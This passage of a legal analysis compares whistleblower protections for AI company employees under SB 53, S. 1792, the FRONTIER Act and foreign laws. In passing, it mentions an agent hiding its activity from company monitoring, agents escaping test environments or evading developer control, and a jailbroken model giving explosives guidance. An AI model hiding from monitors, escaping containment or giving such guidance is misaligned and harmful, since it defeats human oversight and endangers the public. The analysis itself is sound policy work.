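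She might also have something to report if the agent has hidden its activity from the company's monitoring. Such deception can be a critical safety incident even before it harms anyone. The company has 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services, and any employee who reasonably believes it failed to do so can report the violation. Employees can generally use this route for other dangers only after someone has been hurt. In the factory example, the company would have to report the first injury caused by a loss of control as a critical safety incident.

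At a large developer, B is the strongest of the four because skipping a promised test violates the Act itself. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish a framework, but an employee there could report a false public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it may matter whether managers knew that nobody had run the tests.

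SB 53 adds nothing to the general law on C or D. A chatbot that worsens its users' mental illness fits none of the three pathways, and it harms people one at a time.

### How the text changed during 2025

Senator Scott Wiener's previous AI safety bill, SB 1047, also had whistleblower protections, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, the experts observed that conduct may clearly pose a risk and violate company policy without breaking any law, and they suggested that legislators consider broader protection.

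Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), supported whistleblower protection on the grounds that most public bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without information from insiders. The table compares the bill's March draft, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), with the law Newsom signed in September.

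| Element | March 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Number of incidents | No limit | One |
| Link between the developer's activities and the harm | They "will result in" it | They "will materially contribute" to it |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| People protected | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
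| Other protected reports | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Any violation of the Act's transparency rules |

The final law is broader than the draft in some respects: it halves the casualty threshold, loosens the required causal link and protects reports of more kinds of violation. But it protects a much narrower group of people. An Assembly analysis of the September 2 version, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), still described protection for employees and contractors. By September 5, amendments had removed contractors and limited protection to employees with safety responsibilities.

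In *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, the San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for these changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the risk that protected insiders would reveal proprietary information.

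### Criticisms and the case for the design

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk under the Act before it hurts anyone. The San Francisco Public Press misread the Act when it reported that three of the four kinds of incident an employee may report must already have caused injury or death. The list of incidents determines which employees the Act covers, not what they can report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another advocacy group, told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, but the Act requires only reasonable cause to believe. An employee still has to consider whether the harm could exceed the thresholds, and many would give up at that point.

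The objections to coverage and scale are stronger. People outside a company's safety team, such as a network engineer or a contractor who runs tests, often see a danger first, even though the safety team may be the best judge of it. The casualty threshold also excludes warnings that almost everyone would want to hear. For example, a covered employee with excellent evidence that an agent will kill 40 people has no protection under the Act's rule on catastrophic risk.

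The closed list of pathways also produces odd results. An attack on a hospital network falls within the second pathway if a model acts alone, but not if a criminal directs the model, because the attack then has human oversight. This is true regardless of how many patients die. An employee might argue that the model evaded its developer's control by ignoring its safeguards, but that is a strained reading of the third pathway. Luskin also objects to the exclusion for federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed many people's health.

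Even a successful report may lead to no action. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

Gandhi defends the narrow coverage as a balance, arguing that wider protection would give more people the chance to misuse it against a company and that developers have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. His concern about trade secrets is reasonable, but limiting who may receive a report addresses it better than limiting who may make one. SB 53 already confines reports to managers, certain colleagues and government. The provisions on Counsel Stack also exempt these reports from California's public records law and require officials to consider trade secrets before passing them on. Gandhi's argument is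 stronger when applied to litigation, since each additional protected person might sue.

The design is also predictable. A company can tell its staff that the law protects warnings about a few named kinds of disaster and does not cover daily arguments about product quality or the tone of a chatbot. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, nevertheless complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and lacked objective thresholds. The group is right about probability, because "material" could mean almost any likelihood. The casualty and damage figures are clear, but they give less certainty than they appear to, because an employee can rarely estimate them well for a new technology.

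The best argument for the design is that it leaves the general law intact. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves every employee's right under section 1102.5 to report violations, including violations of SB 53. Since SB 53 took effect in 2026, an employee in any job who knows that her company has misled the public about its safety testing often has a violation to report, where previously she often had none. The right to report these violations probably protects more people than the provision on catastrophic risk.

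### Use of the law in 2026

The first official figures on how many people have used the new protection are due on January 1, 2027, the date that the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists for the Attorney General's first annual report on covered employees' disclosures. That annual report will contain only anonymised totals, so it may not show whether any warning changed what a company did. The state was also slow to set up its system for reporting incidents. In early 2026, Mondaq noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released it and was giving developers contact details in the meantime.

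OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how much the list of recipients could matter. Tomek Korbak's work could well have made him a covered employee if California law governed his contract. Section 1107.1 would then protect a warning of catastrophic risk that he gave his manager, but not the same warning given only to METR.

### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law sets no minimum number of victims. A safety tester in New York who warns that an agent could kill 40 people is therefore better protected than her colleague in San Francisco, even though California, unlike New York, has whistleblower provisions written for AI. The same may be true in Illinois, which has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, and a general law worded much like New York's.

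The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 286, would use California's thresholds for catastrophic risk and add a separate category for risks to children. In the version that Representative Doug Fiefia introduced in January 2026, a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The bill defines a "child safety risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The definition covers only chatbots that have at least one million monthly users and are likely to attract minors.

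The bill is meant to protect employees who report "safety concerns" about these models. If that covers both kinds of risk, an employee could make disclosure C about a single case in which a popular chatbot had made a teenager's mental illness much worse. She would have to show that a person who behaved as the chatbot did would have been at least reckless, which would be easier if the company had already seen similar cases.

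## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and related bills in Congress

American engineers who warn of a danger that breaks no law usually depend for protection on a government contract or their state's general law, unless they work on a safety team in California. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House, would give them a federal claim wherever they work. Gitau and colleagues call it the first federal legislation written specifically to protect people inside AI companies. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026.

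### Who the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects employees and independent contractors, including former ones. The bill applies to anyone who pays them for work and whose business affects commerce, which covers practically every American company. It sets no minimum revenue or training compute and doesn't require a link to the public sector. An engineer therefore doesn't have to find out how many operations her employer used to train its model, which she might have to do under SB 53.

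The bill's definition of AI also extends beyond frontier models. One of its five alternatives is a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task. Suppose a hospital technician finds that software for reading scans misses tumours in images from one type of machine, and the hospital keeps using it. The bill could protect him if he reported the problem, even though the hospital isn't a frontier developer.

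The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. The exclusion could cause disputes now that companies build chatbots into ordinary software. A worker could try to avoid it by relying on the alternative about techniques, which the exclusion doesn't cover.

The bill only partly covers people who work for outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues point out that these organisations often test a developer's models under an unpaid partnership. The developer doesn't pay the individual tester, so it isn't her employer under the bill. If METR dismissed a tester because she had reported a developer to Congress, she could bring a claim against METR, since the bill doesn't require the danger she reports to come from her own employer. But if the developer punished her by cutting off her access to its models, she would have no claim against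 it. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

### Security vulnerabilities and AI violations

A worker can report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

Under the bill, a security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the current state of the art. No other part of the bill is limited to the most advanced systems. A lapse can qualify even if it breaks no law and is very unlikely to cause harm. An engineer who finds that one stolen password would open the server holding her company's best model can report it without estimating what a thief would do with the weights.

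An AI violation can be a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill doesn't use the words "public interest," but it requires a danger to the public when a worker reports lawful conduct other than a security lapse, and that requirement serves as the public-interest condition. A worker who reports a violation of federal law doesn't have to show any danger.

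The reference to national security goes further than the federal and New York laws, which mention only public health or safety. It could help an engineer whose agent threatens only data, if the data belong to a company that designs military satellites.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects a federal employee who reports a danger, whereas S. 1792 protects a worker who reports that someone failed to respond appropriately to a danger. In a July 2026 analysis from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research and policy group, Gitau and colleagues say Congress should delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. They say this language is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and requires the worker to establish both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate. Because the bill doesn't define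 an appropriate response, they expect courts to take years to settle the meaning. Until then, a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker isn't protected.

The argument about proof is overstated. S. 1792 also protects a report of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, a standard that Gitau and colleagues themselves praise. The worker therefore doesn't have to prove that the danger was real or that the response was inadequate.

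Suppose an engineer tells a Senate committee that an AI agent can leave its test environment and that her manager closed her fault report without comment. She doesn't know that the security team repaired the fault the night before. Although the company responded appropriately, the bill would still protect her if a reasonable person with her information could have believed otherwise. It would also protect her if the company's response was only cosmetic and such a person could have thought it inadequate.

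The extra words would still make her case harder, because she would have to defend two beliefs instead of one. The belief about the company's response may also depend on information she doesn't have. Engineers can usually see a fault in the system they work on but may not know what the legal department or board has decided to do about it. A court might ask why she didn't find out before going to Congress.

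Gitau and colleagues don't discuss a more serious problem, which is that the wording could leave an initial report of a new danger unprotected, although most people would want an employee to make that report first. If an engineer discovers a fault and emails her manager the same morning, nobody has yet had a chance to respond to the danger. If the company dismisses her that afternoon, it can argue that her email described no failure to respond and was therefore not a protected disclosure. She could reply that running the agent without checking its containment was itself a failure to respond to a known type of danger. That argument is reasonable after the Hugging Face break-in, but it is weaker for a danger nobody has seen before.

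The best case for keeping the phrase is that it addresses employers' worry about facing a claim whenever they dismiss a safety tester, because nearly all of a tester's ordinary findings concern some danger. Careful and careless companies differ in how they respond to those findings, so it makes some sense to protect complaints about the response. The phrase also gives workers a reason to raise a problem inside the company before going to the government.

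But the words "substantial and specific" already exclude many such reports. If a company has effective safeguards against a dangerous capability, the remaining danger may not be substantial, and a routine test result may not describe a danger at all. Congress could encourage internal reporting more directly with a notice rule like New York's, which has exceptions for emergencies. Employers would therefore lose little if Congress deleted the failure-to-respond requirement. A smaller change would protect reports of a danger *or* of a failure to respond to it, and so cover both the engineer's first email and her later complaint that nobody had acted.

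### Where a worker can report

A worker can report outside the company to the Attorney General, a regulatory official or agency, a law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. Within the company, she can report to a supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct or take other action to address it. A research lead who could switch off the agent should therefore qualify as a recipient, though he might not under the federal contractor statutes.

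A warning sent to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, might not be protected, because the center mainly sets voluntary standards and runs tests and may not count as a "regulatory" agency. A worker who wants its experts to see her warning would be safer also sending it to a congressional committee.

The bill does not protect disclosures to a newspaper or to an evaluator such as METR. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed, when using them would be futile or likely to lead to retaliation, or when the danger is imminent and serious. These conditions resemble the EU directive's, except that the danger would not have to come from a breach of law.

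The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, which could matter to an engineer who attaches confidential test logs to her report. Her non-disclosure agreement shouldn't defeat her claim, since a contract can't waive her rights under the bill. Trade secret law is harder to avoid, because the federal immunity for disclosures to officials covers only suspected violations of law. S. 1792 calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation" but imposes no duty to respond, so that immunity might not cover a report of such a failure.

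### Proving retaliation

The bill forbids a company from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a worker because of a protected disclosure. It also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could stop a developer from excluding a former employee from a sale of company shares because she spoke to a Senate committee.

She would complain first to the Department of Labor. The bill adopts the complaint rules of a federal law for airline workers, 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b), which contain the same test as SB 53. She has to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision, and the company must then justify that decision by clear and convincing evidence.

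This test could matter in a case like Ryan Beiermeister's. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections and that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. If her warnings about child safety qualified as protected disclosures, the timing would be useful evidence that they contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway over the discrimination it alleges. Gitau and colleagues want a further rule, borrowed from California, that presumes retaliation if a company acts against an employee within 90 days of the report.

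Because S. 1792 relies on the airline law and sets no other deadline for complaints, workers would have only 90 days to file one. If the Department hasn't decided within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill gives her up to six years to bring that lawsuit, or three years from when she learned the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. But she can't sue without first filing a complaint, so a worker who relied on the six-year figure could lose her claim after 90 days. Congress could prevent this by adding a longer deadline for complaints.

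### Remedies and waivers

A worker who wins gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The Department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

It isn't clear whether "back pay" includes company shares. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, a California case in which the court held that stock options are not wages, and recommend naming equity in the bill. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year would receive $1,114,000 in doubled back pay if equity counts. If only her salary counts, she would receive $557,000, which is no more than she lost. She could also claim the missing shares as compensatory damages, but courts often treat their value as speculative.

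The bill contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose a civil penalty of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime. Workers on visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, so the proposal would treat withdrawing a worker's visa petition because of her report as retaliation, and let her stay and work while her complaint is pending.

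They also ask for injunctions that would keep a worker in her job during the case. These may be less necessary than they suggest, because the airline law already lets the Department of Labor order provisional reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause.

No contract can waive the worker's rights under the bill or require her to go to arbitration before she seeks relief. She could take her case to a federal jury even if she had signed an arbitration clause. An exit agreement couldn't remove her protection for a report to Congress, but the company could still ask her to sign one that claimed to, unless Congress also copied SEC Rule 21F-17, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

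The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives such agreements as a main reason for the bill.

### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much larger AI bill. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of S. 1792, including its rules on who can receive reports, its remedies and its bar on waivers, but changes what a worker can report.

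It leaves out security vulnerabilities, and its definition of an AI violation covers only breaches of federal law. But the section also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees, and one of those paragraphs covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer could therefore report the danger itself, however her company had responded.

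The cross-reference is a risky way to achieve this, because the paragraphs were written for government employees. A company could argue that a private engineer can't make a disclosure under a law that doesn't apply to her. She would answer that section 113 regulates private employers, so the company's reading would give the cross-reference almost no effect. She has the better argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by listing the protected subjects directly.

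The cross-reference may also cover more than the drafters intended. The federal employees' statute covers reports of a violation of any law, and Gitau and colleagues note that it does not distinguish between federal and state law. Read literally, section 113 would protect an employee who reported that a company had broken a state law unrelated to AI. The cross-referenced paragraphs also protect employees who help a colleague with a complaint or refuse an order to break the law. S. 1792 does not cover such refusals, and it covers help only when it is part of an official investigation or proceeding.

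### The four test disclosures

The table assumes that the worker has told a permitted recipient.

| Disclosure | S. 1792 | Section 113 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A: an agent could reach outside computers | Probably, once managers have failed to act | Probably, if the cross-reference covers private workers |
| B: the company skipped promised tests | Only if this broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed | Yes, if the draft's own rules bind the company to its framework |
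| C: a product harms individual users | Probably, if the company knew and did too little | Probably, if the cross-reference covers private workers |
| D: the company cut a researcher's bonus | No | Perhaps, as unpaid wages |

In A, the engineer should describe the danger and what her managers have done about it. Her position is strongest if she told them about the open network route last week and the agent is still running. If the same route would let an outsider copy the model's weights, she can also report a security vulnerability. She is then protected starting with her first email, because that part of the bill doesn't depend on the company's response.

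B shows the effect of counting only federal law. Skipping a promised test can violate SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 isn't an AI violation under S. 1792. The employee would need to report a breach of a federal rule, such as the ban on deceptive commercial practices, which might apply if the company had told customers that it ran the test. Gitau and colleagues would add state laws on AI to the bill, since states have regulated AI faster than Congress has. S. 1792 has no clause that displaces state law, so an employee in California could still report the breach under the state's general whistleblower law, though without the federal remedies.

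The Legal 500 explains the need for the bill with a case close to C, in which chatbots reinforce users' delusions and contribute to mental health crises. Several similar cases would help the employee show a danger to public health, and an internal complaint that managers ignored would help her show the failure to respond. If she knew of only one user, the company could argue that the danger was not to the public.

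D fails under S. 1792 because breaking a contract doesn't violate federal law. The result could be different if the company had cut the researcher's bonus because she was a woman. Pay discrimination violates federal law, and one could argue that an AI company committed it "during" the development of AI. Section 113 might protect even the original complaint, since the cross-reference covers violations of any law, including state wage law.

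### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then divided their draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has 74 pages of rules on safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders, but none of them forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. The reason may be procedural, since the draft was divided by committee jurisdiction and employment law belongs to a different committee. Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he may have expected that bill to cover retaliation.

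The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including employees of AI companies, could report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. But nothing in the bill would stop a company from dismissing an employee it identified as the source of a report. The EU's reporting channel had the same gap during its first eight months.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) and the FRONTIER Act would work better together. The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to comply with their published safety frameworks. A developer that skipped a test it had promised in its framework would then violate federal law, and S. 1792 would protect an employee who reported the violation without requiring the employee to show any danger.

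### What would happen to state protections

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act contain preemption clauses, and neither mentions whistleblowers.

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised this clause, which would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The clause exempts laws of general applicability, so the general whistleblower laws of California, New York and Connecticut would remain enforceable. California's public-policy claim would also remain available because the draft preserves common-law remedies.

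SB 53's protection for safety staff is more exposed to preemption. California could argue that section 1107.1 regulates how companies treat employees, not how they develop models. A company would answer that the section applies only to frontier developers and belongs to a law about frontier AI. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If courts held that the bill preempted section 1107.1, California's safety staff would lose their right to an anonymous internal channel, but section 113 would offer double back pay, cover employees in every job, and set no minimum number of casualties. Most workers would be better off if the cross-reference to danger worked as intended.

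Under the FRONTIER Act, they would get nothing in exchange, so the exact scope of its preemption clause matters more. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: outside audits, developers' incident reports, and their disclosures about catastrophic risk. A ban on punishing an employee for reporting to the Attorney General fits none of these well, because the employee makes the report, not the developer. Section 1107.1 and Connecticut's similar provision would therefore probably survive.

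California's anonymous channel is again more vulnerable. A company must send monthly updates to an employee who has used the channel, and it could argue that each update is a disclosure "to any State, member of the public, or other person" about how it manages catastrophic risk.

The clause could also weaken the general state laws indirectly. If federal law displaced SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, an employee who reported a skipped test would need another legal basis for protection under California's section 1102.5. The FRONTIER Act would eventually supply one, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. But the federal duty would begin up to a year after enactment, while the preemption clause has no such delay. Until the duty began, skipping a promised test might violate neither state nor federal law. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new",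 but Congress could solve the problem more simply by starting both provisions on the same day.

Trahan has been rewriting the bill, and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't yet agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that her version would preempt only state AI laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add rules for AI systems that help build new models. The reported changes don't include whistleblower protection, but if the federal law had none, any state protection would be more stringent and should survive.

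### Progress to December 2026

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. In June 2025, 22 organisations backed the bill in a letter to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy. A year later, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed the referral as the bill's latest action.

In late September 2026, Senator Grassley tried unsuccessfully to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5.

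Supporters of a stalled bill often try to attach it to the defence authorization bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. The fiscal 2027 version was not final at the start of December, when leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on chip exports. It was still uncertain whether the final version would protect AI whistleblowers. In September, Obernolte had suggested that the House might combine the parts of his AI package for a floor vote in December, but the package would protect people who reported a danger only if the FRONTIER Act's text changed.

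Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. S. 1792 has had support from both parties since its introduction, so the change of majority may not hurt it. Whoever reintroduces it could correct the 90-day deadline and the wording on a company's response before a court has to interpret them.

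## Should the law define public interest for frontier AI?

The table shows the result for each law. "Protected" means an employee with good evidence would probably qualify for protection, and "unprotected" means she probably would not. "Uncertain" means the answer depends on a disputed reading of the law or on a fact the disclosure does not settle. The table assumes that she told a permitted recipient and that, in B, California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act required the skipped tests.

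| Law or bill | A: an agent could reach outside computers | B: the company skipped promised tests | C: a product harms individual users | D: the company cut a researcher's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| US contractor statutes, at a company with a government contract | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unprotected |
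| US securities laws | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unprotected |
| California, general law | Unprotected | Protected | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| California, SB 53, for safety staff | Uncertain | Protected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| New York, general law | Protected | Protected from January 2027 | Protected | Uncertain |
| Connecticut, general law | Protected | Uncertain | Protected | Unprotected |
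| United Kingdom | Protected | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| Ireland | Protected | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| EU directive and AI Act | Uncertain | Protected | Uncertain | Unprotected |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 10 | Protected | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| South Korea | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unprotected |
| Japan | Unprotected | Unprotected | Uncertain | Uncertain |
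| Netherlands | Protected | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| S. 1792 (bill) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unprotected |
| Section 113 (draft bill) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The laws in six of the sixteen rows protect both the engineer in A and the employee in C, and none of those six requires a breach of law. In the other ten rows, the employee in C has to point to a violation, a government contract, a misled investor, a possible catastrophe or, under S. 1792, a "failure to appropriately respond". The outcome in D is uncertain in the four rows where a breach of wage law might count.

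A law's results depend more on whether a danger counts by itself, and how serious it has to be, than on whether the law uses the words "public interest". The wording explains very little, since Britain's law uses those words and Ireland's does not, yet they give the same four results. Legislators can settle the two questions about danger in at least five ways.

### An open test for the courts

A legislature could protect any report that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and let judges decide what that means, as British tribunals have done since *Chesterton*. The legislature would then not have to predict new risks. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, doubts that a law about public health would clearly cover the risks of AI persuasion. A model that is very good at changing voters'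 minds may not injure anyone, but most people would call its secret release a matter of public interest.

American case law suggests that if the law leaves a broad phrase undefined, judges may limit it to breaches of the law. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44 states limit dismissals that offend public policy, and that these limits can protect disclosures "in the public interest". But it adds that courts have required the worker to identify a specific statutory violation.

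A legislature could prevent this by stating that no breach is necessary. It could also note that Britain's hard cases are mostly about pay and conditions rather than danger to strangers. That is less reassuring for an engineer in Texas, because courts there would have no British precedents to follow and might take years to set their own.

### A general standard of danger

The Institute for Law & AI recommends protecting people who believe in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" potential danger to public health, public safety or national security. Ganz and Koch also prefer a general danger standard and advise legislators not to specify how the harm must come about.

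The Institute illustrates the advantage with the example of a model that, after a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The draft of SB 53 that it examined would probably not have protected an employee who reported this, because the draft's list of risks did not include conventional explosives. The enacted list does not include them either. Under a general standard, the employee would only need to show how serious and concrete the danger was.

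Some employers are already subject to this wording. Illinois's general law protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses such a danger "to employees, public health, or safety". A frontier AI act signed there in July 2026 also protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

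The word "specific" is the weak point, because under the *Chambers* decisions it could exclude a researcher who sees a 2 per cent chance of mass casualties. The legislature could fix this by keeping the phrase and telling courts to consider probability and severity together. But that would make the older cases a less reliable guide, and they are one of the main reasons to choose the phrase.

Wilson and colleagues would go further and protect reports of a "significant risk to public welfare", including harm to individuals and the environment. Their wording would cover C more easily, but there would be no case law on it at first.

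### A numerical threshold

A threshold like SB 53's lets legislators offer strong remedies without exposing companies to a claim over every product complaint, and it gives judges a standard for what counts as serious. Ganz and Koch accept SB 53's figures as a "lower bar" than the standard they prefer.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, calls SB 53's standard "prohibitively high". They point to biased hiring software, data centres' energy use and harm to children's mental health. A defender of the threshold can fairly say that those subjects belong in laws on discrimination, energy and child safety, but that argument doesn't cover an agent that could kill 40 people.

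Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figures to limit when the government could block a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk above those figures from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order.

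A high threshold makes sense for an order to stop a model, because a mistaken order could cost the developer an enormous amount. A mistaken warning to a regulator only leads to an inquiry, so a warning should require much weaker evidence.

A numerical threshold could still be useful if it only added protection. A statute could treat any risk above the threshold as substantial and leave smaller risks to the general standard.

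### A list that a regulator can extend

A list of dangers would work better for AI than a list of statutes, because an employee wouldn't have to find an offence. She could check whether the danger she was concerned about was on the list, and a regulator could add new ones within weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the regulator could have added any agent able to leave its test environment. Japan's cabinet already extends its list of statutes by order.

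A fixed list can cover events that happen after it is written. The pathways in SB 53, which California wrote in 2025, include cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, and both describe the 2026 break-in quite well. But the list omits conventional explosives and persuasion, and it may also omit the next unexpected harm.

The larger problem is that regulators depend on insiders to learn about new risks, but an insider who reports an unlisted risk has no protection. Adding the risk to the list afterwards would protect her colleagues, and perhaps her if the change applied to past reports, but she would have to report it without knowing whether she would be protected. The regulator could add an item for "any similar danger", but the list would then be a set of examples under a general standard, and that is a good reason to write it that way from the start.

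The Institute for Law & AI would instead have regulators design the reporting process. It notes that federal laws on railways and road transport direct an agency to set up a process for reporting "security problems, deficiencies, or vulnerabilities". An AI law could likewise let a regulator decide how people report, while specifying which reports are protected.

### Excluding only personal grievances

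Ireland's approach requires the least of the employee. The law protects her report if it tends to show a danger or a breach and concerns more than her own treatment. She doesn't have to estimate casualties or think about the public. This suits engineers, who often report a fault without realising how dangerous it is.

A company would object that its engineers file hundreds of fault reports, so almost anyone it dismisses will have written one. Protecting only reports of danger or breach would exclude some of these, but many software faults are arguably dangerous to somebody. The usual answer is that the employee still has to connect her dismissal to the report, and companies rarely dismiss people for filing bug reports.

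The strength of that answer depends on the burden of proof, which falls mostly on the company under SB 53 and S. 1792. If a routine bug report could trigger that burden, an employer might spend a lot defending an ordinary dismissal. A legislature therefore has some reason to pair the broad Irish approach with an ordinary burden of proof, and more reason to require a serious danger if it wants to put most of the burden on the company.

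### Whether an employee can tell in advance

The best recent evidence on what deters insiders comes from *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published in March 2026. GAO reviewed documents and interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. It chose the agencies and organisations by judgment, so the interviews can't show how common a problem is.

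Most of the specialists said that fear of retaliation keeps people silent, and most said that confidentiality agreements do too when they are too broad or unclear about which reports are allowed. Two mentioned the cost of legal advice. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told GAO that some people had refused to help an investigation, or had limited their help, because of an agreement. Others spoke only after telling the company under investigation, as their agreements required.

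Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey of AI employees but do not say how many took part. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, not dismissal. Another did not know of any government channel and thought using one would break a confidentiality agreement.

Neither GAO nor Wilson and colleagues compared workers under broad laws with workers under narrow ones. Their evidence supports better notices, cheap advice and a ban on silencing agreements more directly than it supports any particular definition of public interest. A clear definition would probably help too, because it would make the advice cheaper. GAO mentions a Congressional Research Service memo with more than 1,400 entries on state anti-retaliation provisions, and few engineers could work through those without a lawyer.

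The exclusion for personal grievances is the easiest of the five options for an employee to apply. A list gives her certainty if it includes the risk she wants to report. The numerical threshold may be the hardest to use, although it looks the most precise, because she can know a great deal about a fault without knowing whether it would injure 30 people or 300.

Even an employee who is sure of her rights may hesitate if enforcing them takes years. Wilson and colleagues report that the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. He filed it under the aviation law whose procedure S. 1792 would copy, although the bill's 180-day limit would let a worker go to court sooner.

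### Weak claims

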